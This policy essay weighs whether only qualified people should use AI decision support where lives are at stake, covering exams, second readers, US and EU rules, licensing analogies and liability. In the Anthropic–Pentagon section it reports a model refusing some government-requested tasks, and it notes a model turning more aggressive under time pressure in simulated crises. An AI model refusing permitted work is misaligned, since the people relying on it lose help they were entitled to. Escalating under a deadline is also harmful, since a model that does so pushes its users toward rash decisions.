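A hospital manager with the power to hold back the VA's contract list could have caught an unqualified operator's mistakes. A stricter rule would have kept that operator away from the tool altogether. The case for letting only qualified people use AI decision support when lives depend on the outcome rests on four premises:

1. A misread output can cause grave harm that nobody can undo.
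2. Qualified people misread outputs less often than unqualified people do.
3. An organisation can test whether someone is qualified.
4. Keeping unqualified people away from the tools costs less than the harm it prevents.

A ban needs all four, and the one about costs is the weakest.

### Grave harm, and who misreads

The cases so far support the premise about grave harm, but imperfectly. The Chinese ship case is the clearest example of an operator trusting a wrong output, and nobody was hurt. In Minab more than 120 children died, but AI was at most part of the cause. Misread outputs can plausibly kill people, but nobody knows how often they do. AI tools may also leave operators less time to reconsider. One of CNN's sources said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

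Most uses of these tools carry no such risk, so a ban that covered everyone on GenAI.mil would mainly stop people from rewording emails.

There is good evidence that people who know the subject misread AI output less often. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and very experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners. There is much less evidence that courses on AI help.

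Automated advice can still mislead qualified people. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a small 1992 experiment in a NASA flight simulator. An automatic checklist suggested shutting down one engine, although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. All the crews presumably knew how to read an engine gauge, so restricting use to competent pilots would not have prevented the error.

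Another objection to restricting use is that experts are too sure of themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment with financial decisions, notes that credentialed professionals tend to be skilled and confident in their judgment. Clinicians are likely to favor their own expertise over an AI tool's output, according to *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). This harms patients when the tool is right, though it helps them when the tool is wrong. But experts' overconfidence is a poor reason to admit unqualified people, who can be just as confident and know less. An exam can also fail experts who reject too many of the tool's correct answers.

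### What an exam can measure

An employer can test how well people read a tool's outputs by planting errors among them, but a short exam gives a rough result. Suppose the exam contains 20 planted errors and people must catch at least 12 to pass. Someone who would catch half of all errors in the long run has a 25% chance of passing, and someone who would catch 70% has an 11% chance of failing. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 60, both chances fall below 3%, but the exam takes five times as long.

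Some people who would be safe in practice will fail even a long exam. Jason Brennan, a Georgetown University philosopher who wants voters to take exams, admits this about his own proposal. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but has good reason to trust her well-informed sister's choice. Similarly, an intelligence analyst who can't judge a shipment of chemicals would fail a chemistry test, but her reports would still be sound if she always phoned a chemist before writing about one.

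Credentials also go out of date. An analyst who passed in March may be using a new model by September, with different weaknesses and confidence figures that mean something else. The analyst may change too. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the judgment they need to question it. Their argument is based on Aristotle's idea that people form their character by habit, not on measurements of commanders.

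The remedy is to let parts of a qualification expire at different times. Knowing how to use base rates or trace a claim to its source should stay useful for years. A certificate for one tool could lapse whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. The analyst could then renew it by passing a short test on new planted errors.

Experts who write the exam may also use it to protect their own position. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal to license AI users, contrasts licences that protect the public, such as those for physicians, with licences for florists, which mostly restrict access and drive up prices. Brennan similarly expects that a governing party or interest group might try to capture a voter exam. An organisation could check for this by asking people who passed and people who failed to find a new set of planted errors. If both groups catch about the same number, the exam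 is probably doing more to protect jobs than to protect lives.

### When a ban leaves people without advice

Qualified people are scarce, so if unqualified staff were banned from using AI tools, they would have to answer some questions without an expert or a tool. Suppose unqualified staff put 1,000 questions a month to an AI tool and make 30 harmful mistakes. After a ban, qualified people have time to take over 400 questions and make 4 mistakes. The unqualified staff have to answer the other 600 without the tool.

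If unaided staff get 2% of the 600 questions wrong, they make 12 mistakes, and the ban cuts the total from 30 to 16. If they get 5% wrong, they make 30 mistakes, and the total rises to 34. The ban makes no difference to the total when they get about 4.3% wrong (26 ÷ 600). To defend a ban, an organisation therefore has to know how well its staff do without the tool, which few measure.

Whether to restrict use probably depends a lot on the task. In the British medical study, people without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, so a ban would have made little difference to them. It could matter much more to a dam manager who has no hydrologist to call and would lose a reliable flood forecast.

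People may also get round a ban. An analyst in a hurry can ask a chatbot on a personal phone without mentioning the chatbot in the report. Readers would then know as little about the source as the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship did, and the employer would have no log to examine.

### When the model is better than the expert

With a strong model, a lay user might make better decisions than an expert without one. Few studies compare the two directly, and the closest evidence is mixed. According to *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written tests for AI in law and finance, some studies find that AI help makes decisions more consistent and less tiring, while others find that it amplifies errors when the model is wrong. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) cites studies in which people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone.

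Even if the claim is true, it compares the wrong people wherever an expert is available, because a ban on unqualified users would still let the expert use the same model.

An expert using a model may be no more accurate than a lay user using it. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, and a lay user always follows it. If an expert accepts 97% of its correct answers and catches half of its wrong ones, she is right 94.65% of the time (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.5), slightly less often than the lay user. Out of 1,000 answers, she stops 25 wrong ones and rejects about 29 correct ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer leads to an air strike and a rejected one to a delay, but on routine questions it wastes her time. As models improve, organisations should therefore be able to open up routine uses to lay users long before lethal ones.

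### Brennan, Estlund and the elected leader

Elected leaders lawfully start wars and cut budgets without having to show any expertise, so it seems odd to require expertise before they can ask a chatbot about such decisions.

Brennan thinks leaders owe people competence. He starts with a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts. He argues that enforcing its verdict would be unjust, even if the defendant is guilty and the same jurors decided every other case well. Like juries, governments impose grave decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions from ministers, police officers and military leaders too. He extends this to voters. His examples include a government that deepens a recession by raising trade barriers and military leaders who start a war by misrepresenting intelligence.

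His principle applies to how people decide as well as to who decides. He imagines a physician who chooses a drug by asking a witch doctor to read the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. The physician has wronged the patient even if the drug is the right one. A president who orders a raid because a chatbot produced an unsupported figure of 64% has likewise decided badly, even if the target is there and the president has a degree in military history.

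David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) denies that this gives them the right to rule, and calls the inference from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

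Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund adds that educated people may share biases that nobody has noticed yet and that could outweigh their knowledge. An election can pass the test if it does better than chance and better than the other methods that every reasonable person could accept, even if it doesn't find the best answer.

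The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason to be in charge than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Brennan answers more carefully that he isn't proposing to make experts the bosses, only to stop incompetent people from being bosses. This avoids the fallacy, but someone still has to decide who counts as incompetent, and Brennan grants for the sake of argument that no exam would be acceptable to all reasonable people. He defends exams as the lesser injustice, comparable to a minimum voting age, which also draws an imperfect line.

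Democracy and expertise may conflict less than this suggests. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy tends to put competent people in power, in a way that escapes Estlund's objections. That may be right about general ability, but voters rarely ask candidates how they would check a chatbot's answer.

Estlund and Brennan can both have most of what they want if a leader is required to have a qualified person beside her when she uses an AI tool. This takes away none of her authority and makes people more likely to get the competent decision Brennan thinks they are owed. Requiring her to pass an exam before she may decide would give whoever writes the exam a say in who governs, which is what Estlund objects to. The adviser must not be able to hide the tool's output from her, or the power would pass to the adviser.

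The election of an American president also can't justify carelessness towards people who had no vote in it, such as the families in Minab. Brennan writes mainly about citizens, but one of his reasons, that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk through negligent decisions, applies equally to foreigners.

### Four alternatives to a ban

An organisation could let anyone consult an AI tool but restrict who can approve the resulting action. A qualified person would have to sign before an agency ended a contract or a crew boarded a ship. Many professions already work this way. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) cites physicians who sign diagnoses and engineers who stamp structural plans, and explains that a person must take responsibility for such decisions even if AI did the underlying work. The weakness is that the signature comes late, when the signer may be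 relying on information that already contains errors. In Minab, several groups of reviewers approved the target based on the same wrong record.

Another approach is to require more competence from users as the possible harm grows. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that voters, too, need more competence when a vote has greater consequences. In its *Responsible AI in action Summary*, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation advises agencies to require greater explainability from tools that support higher-impact decisions. But when people ask an AI tool a question, they often can't tell how serious the outcome will be.

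Qualified people can cover more questions as second readers than by answering every question themselves. If an expert needs two hours to answer a question but only 15 minutes to check someone else's answer against its sources, she can check eight times as many questions as she could answer. The qualified people who had time for 400 questions in the example above could check all 1,000 and have most of their month left, but they would miss more errors than if they had done the work themselves.

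French and Lindsay propose changing the tool so that it always offers several options, with arguments for and against each. They argue that a single option makes the software seem authoritative. In their account of the Vincennes, which is the reverse of Kahn and colleagues' account, the Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew accepted the identification. Whichever account is right, a screen that showed "airliner" and "fighter" side by side, with the evidence for each, might have prompted the crew to check again.

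Nobody has shown in a trial that having an AI tool list options, rather than recommend one, works in combat. The list can still steer people by leaving options out, and a user can get around the design by typing "Which would you choose?"

### Three users

The alternatives work differently for a head of government facing an attack, an intelligence analyst asking about a cargo, and an official looking for contracts to cut.

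| Rule | Head of government in a crisis | Intelligence analyst | Official cutting a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unqualified use | She must ask through a qualified operator | Only someone who knows the cargo and the tool may ask | Only someone who knows health care and the tool may ask |
| Restrict the action | Adds little, because she gives the order | Could stop a boarding, perhaps late | Works well |
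| Restrict by gravity | Strictest rules from the start | May miss a routine note that later becomes grave | May miss small contracts |
| Qualified second reader | Works if there is time | Works well for alarming answers | Works for flagged contracts |
| Options only | Works well | Helps a little | Helps a little |

Restricting who may act achieves the least with the head of government, because she already has the authority to act. In the United States, nobody has to countersign a president's order to use nuclear weapons. A second reader who sees both her question and the full answer can help her. If she asks how to respond to a blockade and mentions a deadline, an adviser who knows the tool might warn her that GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under time limits in Payne's simulated crises. Options without a recommendation also suit her because she has to choose between responses.

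The analyst is trying to establish a fact, so a list of options is less useful. A tool that listed dairy pumps, industrial valves and centrifuge parts as possible cargoes would at least show that the cargo was uncertain, but someone would still have to check the manifest. A rule based on how serious a question seems could fail here too, because the analyst's question may have looked routine. A second reader would probably have caught the error before the report went out, while it was still easy to fix.

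Second readers and signatures can't catch an error that keeps an intelligence analyst from writing a report. If a chatbot wrongly identifies centrifuge parts as dairy pumps, for example, she may write nothing, leaving nothing for anyone to check or sign. Only her own competence can catch that error, unless her office also has someone check a sample of the answers that raised no alarm. The argument for restricting who may use the chatbot is therefore stronger for intelligence analysts than it first appears.

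Letting unqualified people query an AI tool is easiest to justify in the budget official's case. He has time, and a wrongly flagged contract does no harm until somebody cancels it. If the tool misses a useless contract, the agency wastes money but no patient loses a service, so reviewers can concentrate on the contracts it flags. Lavingia's tool flagged more than 2,000. At half an hour each, 25 people could have read them in a 40-hour week, and a hospital manager could then have approved each cancellation.

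A rule based on the gravity of each decision would probably be too lenient with the budget official. A contract for inspecting patient lifts may cost less than a missile, and no single cancellation looks like a matter of life and death, but small risks spread over millions of people can add up to more deaths than the Minab strike caused. The official's agency would have to judge gravity by what happens if a service stops, and add up the risks of all the cancellations on the list before deciding how much checking the list needs.

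For most tasks, these alternatives prevent much of the harm a ban would, while letting more people get advice. A ban makes the most sense when an operator has only minutes to decide, the action can't be undone, and a second reader couldn't finish in time. Stanislav Petrov's post at the Soviet warning bunker met all three conditions.

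## Rules on who may use the tools

Governments test airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, and retest them throughout their careers. No government is known to license people to use AI decision support in the same way. The rules that affect its use mostly regulate weapons, medical software or particular decisions. Several require trained or competent people, but hardly any explain how an employer would check whether someone is competent.

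### Weapons are covered, targeting software isn't

Directive 3000.09 binds everyone in the US Defense Department who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the display and see which actions the weapon will take and which they must take themselves. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins, and again before the forces receive it.

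The directive is much less exact about people. The armed services design the training under policy set by the under secretary for personnel, so in practice an operator probably counts as trained after taking whatever course the service provides.

The directive also excludes any system that isn't a weapon, so it leaves out most decision-support tools. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets and rank them for an operator. The same function can therefore be covered in a missile battery but not on a targeting analyst's laptop.

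*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead extend the directive to cover decision support, make a named person accountable for each engagement, and require careful human review of every AI-generated target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes only tighter definitions.

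The CSIS proposal makes sense for Maven, which exists to find and rank targets. It would do nothing about the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, because the analyst wasn't using it to select targets. A duty to review targets carefully would also change little if reviewers still had only minutes for each one.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Military Times still cited the 2023 version when it covered the September congressional hearing on military AI.

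The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the April 2026 text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says this requires clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Software that began an attack on its own would presumably count as an autonomous weapon, so the directive would cover a targeting tool only once the human operator had lost most of their role.

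### AI for three million people

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of its three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of secrecy. Under the strategy, the department should have new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

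The strategy requires no training or test for the people who will use the models. It sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into a statute. If a general introduced an exam for analysts, the board could waive it unless Congress had required the exam by statute.

In a separate release, the Department of War offers all employees free training for GenAI.mil. In his letter introducing the service, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected every member of the department to log in, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This arrangement is weaker than requiring training before use.

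The lack of an exam is probably fine for most of the three million. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is meant for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and an exam would waste the time of people who summarise supply manuals. But the strategy has no separate rule for the much smaller number who write intelligence reports or review targets.

The clearest published limit on GenAI.mil concerns data. Arroyo (2025) explains in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the service could handle sensitive information but not secrets at its launch. A rule like that might have stopped the analyst in the Chinese ship incident from giving a chatbot secret intercepts, but it would have applied equally to an expert on nuclear cargoes because it doesn't depend on the user's expertise.

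NSPM-11 may fill part of the gap. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence until 3 October 2026 to develop and implement a curriculum that teaches "relevant personnel" what current AI can and can't do. The memorandum doesn't define who is relevant, require an exam or stop anyone from using AI before taking the course.

It also cancelled Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and "associated guidance", which presumably includes a companion framework that was stricter about operators. That framework came close to requiring tool competence for high-impact uses, since agencies had to train and assess an AI system's operators, including on its limits and the ways it was likely to fail.

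The White House ordered a replacement policy for national security systems that must be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules, in a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, require agencies to give operators of high-impact AI enough training to interpret its outputs and act on them. AI counts as high-impact only when its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs could argue that a tool like Lavingia's was not high-impact because department staff reviewed every contract, though this argument is weaker the less time those staff have.

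### Promises, bills and proposals for military operators

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, has a broader training clause than the directive. The clause calls on states to train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments and reduce automation bias. The declaration expressly covers decision support.

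If the United States had fully carried out the declaration, the reviewers in Minab would have needed to know that Maven did not check whether database records were up to date. But the declaration isn't legally binding, nobody inspects the training, and each state decides for itself how much understanding is enough.

Congress has mostly regulated the models rather than their users. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The act also adds AI to the department's mandatory cybersecurity training, though that concerns security threats more than users misreading an AI's answers.

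Robots are getting more attention than decision support. The Senate's draft of the 2027 act would create a robotics command with dedicated career fields, but the House had no matching provision, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon told officials in a memo of 30 November to direct the armed services on career fields and job ratings for robotics by 4 December, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Drone operators may soon have a recognised speciality with its own standards, but the memo contains nothing similar for people who read the software's target lists.

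The most detailed proposal for military operators comes from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco and colleagues' review of military decision support. Under the proposal, individual operators would have to qualify, whole units would be certified regularly, and commanders would define when and where their staff may use a tool. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, who would teach colleagues about AI and record software faults and user mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents.

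That officer could have helped the analyst with the ship's manifest, since the analyst may not have known whom to call. The records would be even more useful, because they would show how often people misread outputs, a figure no armed force has published. The qualifications would mean little if a unit's own commander decided who passed, because a commander who needs 1,000 targets approved by tomorrow has a strong reason to pass everybody.

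### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on competence, but its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an exam or sets a minimum amount of training, so the national regulators who check compliance would have to work out what "necessary" competence means in a hospital or a benefits office.

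The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

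Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. As first adopted, it required developers and organisations using AI to do their best to give staff enough AI literacy for their work. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal was to replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training, so the original wording may no longer apply. Even under that wording, a company could comply by giving staff a short course with no test, which could leave them with misplaced confidence.

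The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could buy Maven and let anyone operate it without breaching the Act.

It would also fail to cover some deadly civilian decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether a particular person gets public health care, but apparently not deciding which hospital contracts to cancel. It probably wouldn't cover a finance ministry that asked a general-purpose chatbot for programmes to cut, either. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. Many developers of decision-support tools will want to claim this exemption.

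### Reserving decisions for licensed professionals

American health law relies on existing licences. A 2016 statute exempts software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, without having to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test to the software's maker.

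For a drug recommendation, this could mean showing the patient's kidney results and the guideline that links them to the dose. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients can't use the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also said that a professional can't properly review the basis of advice when an emergency leaves no time to do so. It loosened the guidance in January 2026, including for some software that offers only one recommendation.

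The concern about time would also apply to targeting. But the FDA's test establishes only that a doctor *could* review the advice, and even physicians trained to use AI scored much lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. The test also doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if doctors ask it medical questions.

Some states regulate the decision itself. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse it. A general licence is not enough, since a dermatologist may not be competent to judge whether heart surgery is necessary. An intelligence agency could adopt similar wording to keep a specialist in armoured vehicles from signing reports on chemicals. A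 2025 Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks but not to make therapeutic decisions.

These laws don't require the professional to know anything about AI, and a licence doesn't ensure that they read the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, those doctors could all have satisfied a rule that only a physician may refuse a claim. A minimum review time, or a regulator who samples the files, would do more to ensure that claims are properly reviewed than requiring another qualification.

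### What developers require of their users

Developers can set conditions for anyone who uses their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, essential government services and national security.

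Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review advice on subjects such as health, law and insurance before it reaches the public. The requirement covers consumer products, so it probably wouldn't apply to a tool that an agency built for its own staff.

Both policies mainly bind businesses that build services on the models, and neither prevents a parent from asking about a child's fever. The developers have little ability to check whether those businesses comply. They can use software to scan conversations for signs of misuse, and they can close accounts. But they can't see whether a cardiologist read an answer before a clinic sent it to a patient, or whether a reviewer whom a government office describes as qualified understands water treatment.

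Both companies have also limited some of their most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to approved users. This approval is the closest thing to a licence that developers issue, but its main purpose is to keep out people who might attack computer systems. An honest analyst with a government email address would easily pass the check but could still misread a confidence score.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

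In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a developer may limit military use of its models at all. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. When negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from military systems and contractors' defence work.

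He issued two designations, each under a different law. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority worried mainly about reliability. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would fail in the same way during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had later resolved those refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.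 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law against sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

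Both sides have a serious argument. Anthropic says AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a developer is well placed to know its own model's faults. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, objects to a private company inserting its opinions into the chain of command, and voters can't remove a company's managers. The majority's worry also matters for training, because an operator who doesn't know which requests a model will refuse lacks part of the tool competence needed to plan around it.

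Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered decision support, though. Claude had helped rank targets in Iran, and the company's objections didn't rule out that use as long as people made the decisions. The limits also applied to how Claude was used, regardless of who used it.

The Pentagon's January strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". That clause would seem to prevent a developer from insisting that analysts be trained if no law requires it. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) takes these to be companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Training requirements for military users will therefore probably have to come from Congress or the Pentagon.

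### How pilots and reactor operators qualify

A general pilot's licence isn't enough to command an airliner. The captain also needs a type rating, which covers one type of aircraft. American reactor operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the particular plant where they work. Both systems test people again and again:

| | Airline captain | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
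| First test | Oral and practical test for the aircraft type | Written exam and operating test |
| Limited to | One aircraft type | One plant |
| Later tests | Usually a check every year, with more simulator work between checks | Operating test every year, written exam every two years |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
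| Simulator | Replica of the cockpit | Simulator modelled on the plant |

A reactor operator's licence expires after six years. An operator who hasn't worked enough shifts must spend at least 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again, even if they have passed every exam.

If a licence covers only one machine, regulators must decide when a modified machine counts as a new one. Boeing's 737 MAX shared a type rating with the previous 737, and pilots could move to it after a short computer course. The course didn't cover new software that could push the nose down on the basis of one faulty sensor. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. American regulators then required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

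### What a chatbot licence could borrow

Simulator training is the airline practice that carries over best to AI tools. Airlines have to buy expensive replicas because nobody can safely practise an engine fire in the air, but an intelligence office can train people on the actual chatbot, with errors planted among its answers to old questions. This works for identifying cargo or checking whether a building is a barracks, but not for predicting how Iran will respond to a blockade, because no one knows the correct answer.

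The simulator would also cover fewer of the possible failures than a pilot's does. Engineers can list the ways an engine fails and write a procedure for each. A chatbot may fail because someone worded a question differently, so a test can only reveal some of its mistakes.

Requirements for regular tests and recent practice also carry over easily. An analyst who hadn't caught a planted error in three months could lose the right to issue reports alone until she had worked some cases with a colleague. This would address fading skills better than a certificate that lasts a whole career.

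A rule that qualifies people on only one machine is harder to copy. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, and each could differ from the last in ways nobody has described to users, as the 737 MAX did. If it changed models six times a year and gave all three million people a half-hour test each time, the testing would take 9 million hours a year, the work of about 4,500 full-time staff. If only 20,000 people who write intelligence reports or review targets took the test, it would take 60,000 hours, the work of about 30 staff. Retesting is practical if the Pentagon first works out who needs it.

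A licence to use an AI tool would be too broad if it named only the tool. A pilot's rating for the Boeing 737 covers nearly everything the aircraft does, because it only carries people and freight between airports, but a rating for a chatbot would cover translation, chemistry and nuclear strategy. The licence would have to name a task as well, such as identifying cargo with a particular model. An analyst might then hold three or four ratings and need a colleague for any other task.

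A federal regulator sets the standard for pilots and reactor operators and can withdraw their licences, even where their employers run much of the training and testing. Military analysts would need examiners from outside their own unit, because a commander who is short of staff shouldn't be the only person deciding who is ready.

A licence to use a chatbot would be harder to enforce than a pilot's or reactor operator's licence, because cockpits and reactor control rooms are secured, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. An intelligence office could enforce it by refusing to circulate any report based on AI that doesn't name a person with a current rating for the task. Someone could still use a chatbot without mentioning it in the report, so the office would also have to compare a sample of reports with their original sources.

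## Who answers when an output is misread

Because no law licenses people to use AI decision support, courts and inquiries judge a fatal mistake by older rules about carelessness, crime and faulty products. Suppose that nobody had caught the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship, the boarding had gone ahead and two sailors had died in a gunfight. Their families could try to blame five parties:

| Party | Test | What the families must prove | What usually defeats the claim |
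|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (operator) | Carelessness | A competent analyst would have checked the cargo, and the check would have prevented the deaths | Federal employees' personal immunity |
| Commander (decision-maker) | Carelessness, or a crime | The commander knew or should have known that the report was unreliable | The report looked normal |
| Military command (deploying organisation) | Careless training, staffing or checking | A reasonable safeguard was missing and would have stopped the boarding | Government immunity for policy choices and combat |
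| Chatbot company (developer) | A defective product or careless design | The chatbot was unsafe for a use the company should have expected | A person made the decision, or the government approved the design |
| United States (state) | A breach of international law | Its forces acted unlawfully | No court can hear the case without its consent |

The analyst may be the easiest to identify, but American law shields federal employees from negligence suits over their work and makes the government the defendant instead. The military could still discipline the analyst, but this wouldn't compensate the families.

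The harder it was to tell that the report's findings came from a chatbot, the stronger the commander's defence. It would be hard to call an officer careless for trusting a report in the standard format, unless someone had warned them that chatbots were producing false findings.

The moral case against the command is probably the strongest, because it could have required a check on every report that used a chatbot. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the invented figures for the ship, a $2,000 check would prevent an expected loss of $800,000, so leaving it out is clearly negligent. Judges seldom do this calculation with real numbers. In a suit against the government they may not consider negligence at all, because Congress has kept the government immune for decisions that involve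 policy judgment, such as how much training to pay for.

After the crew of the Vincennes misread information from its Aegis combat system and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because Congress has not allowed suits against the government over combat in wartime, and the court gave the companies similar protection. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

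China could also bring a claim for the boarding. A state is responsible for what its forces do, and China wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. A warship generally may not board another country's ship on the high seas without permission, though the United States might claim a wartime right to search neutral ships for goods bound for its enemy. China would struggle to find a court to hear the claim, since the International Court of Justice can hear only cases between states that accept its authority.

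### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for certain harms, even if no immunity stands in the way. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine forms its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use.
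3. Neither its developers nor its operators can therefore predict and control everything it does.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Robert Sparrow applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding the premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths. He rules out the programmers, because they may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander, because he didn't choose that target, and the machine, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

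The usual reply is that people chose to deploy the machine. Someone who can't predict what it will do can still know that it is unpredictable and leave it switched off. A zoo that lets a tiger roam among the visitors is responsible if someone gets hurt, even though no keeper could have predicted whom the tiger would attack. If this reply is right, Matthias is wrong to hold people responsible only when they can predict and control the machine's particular actions.

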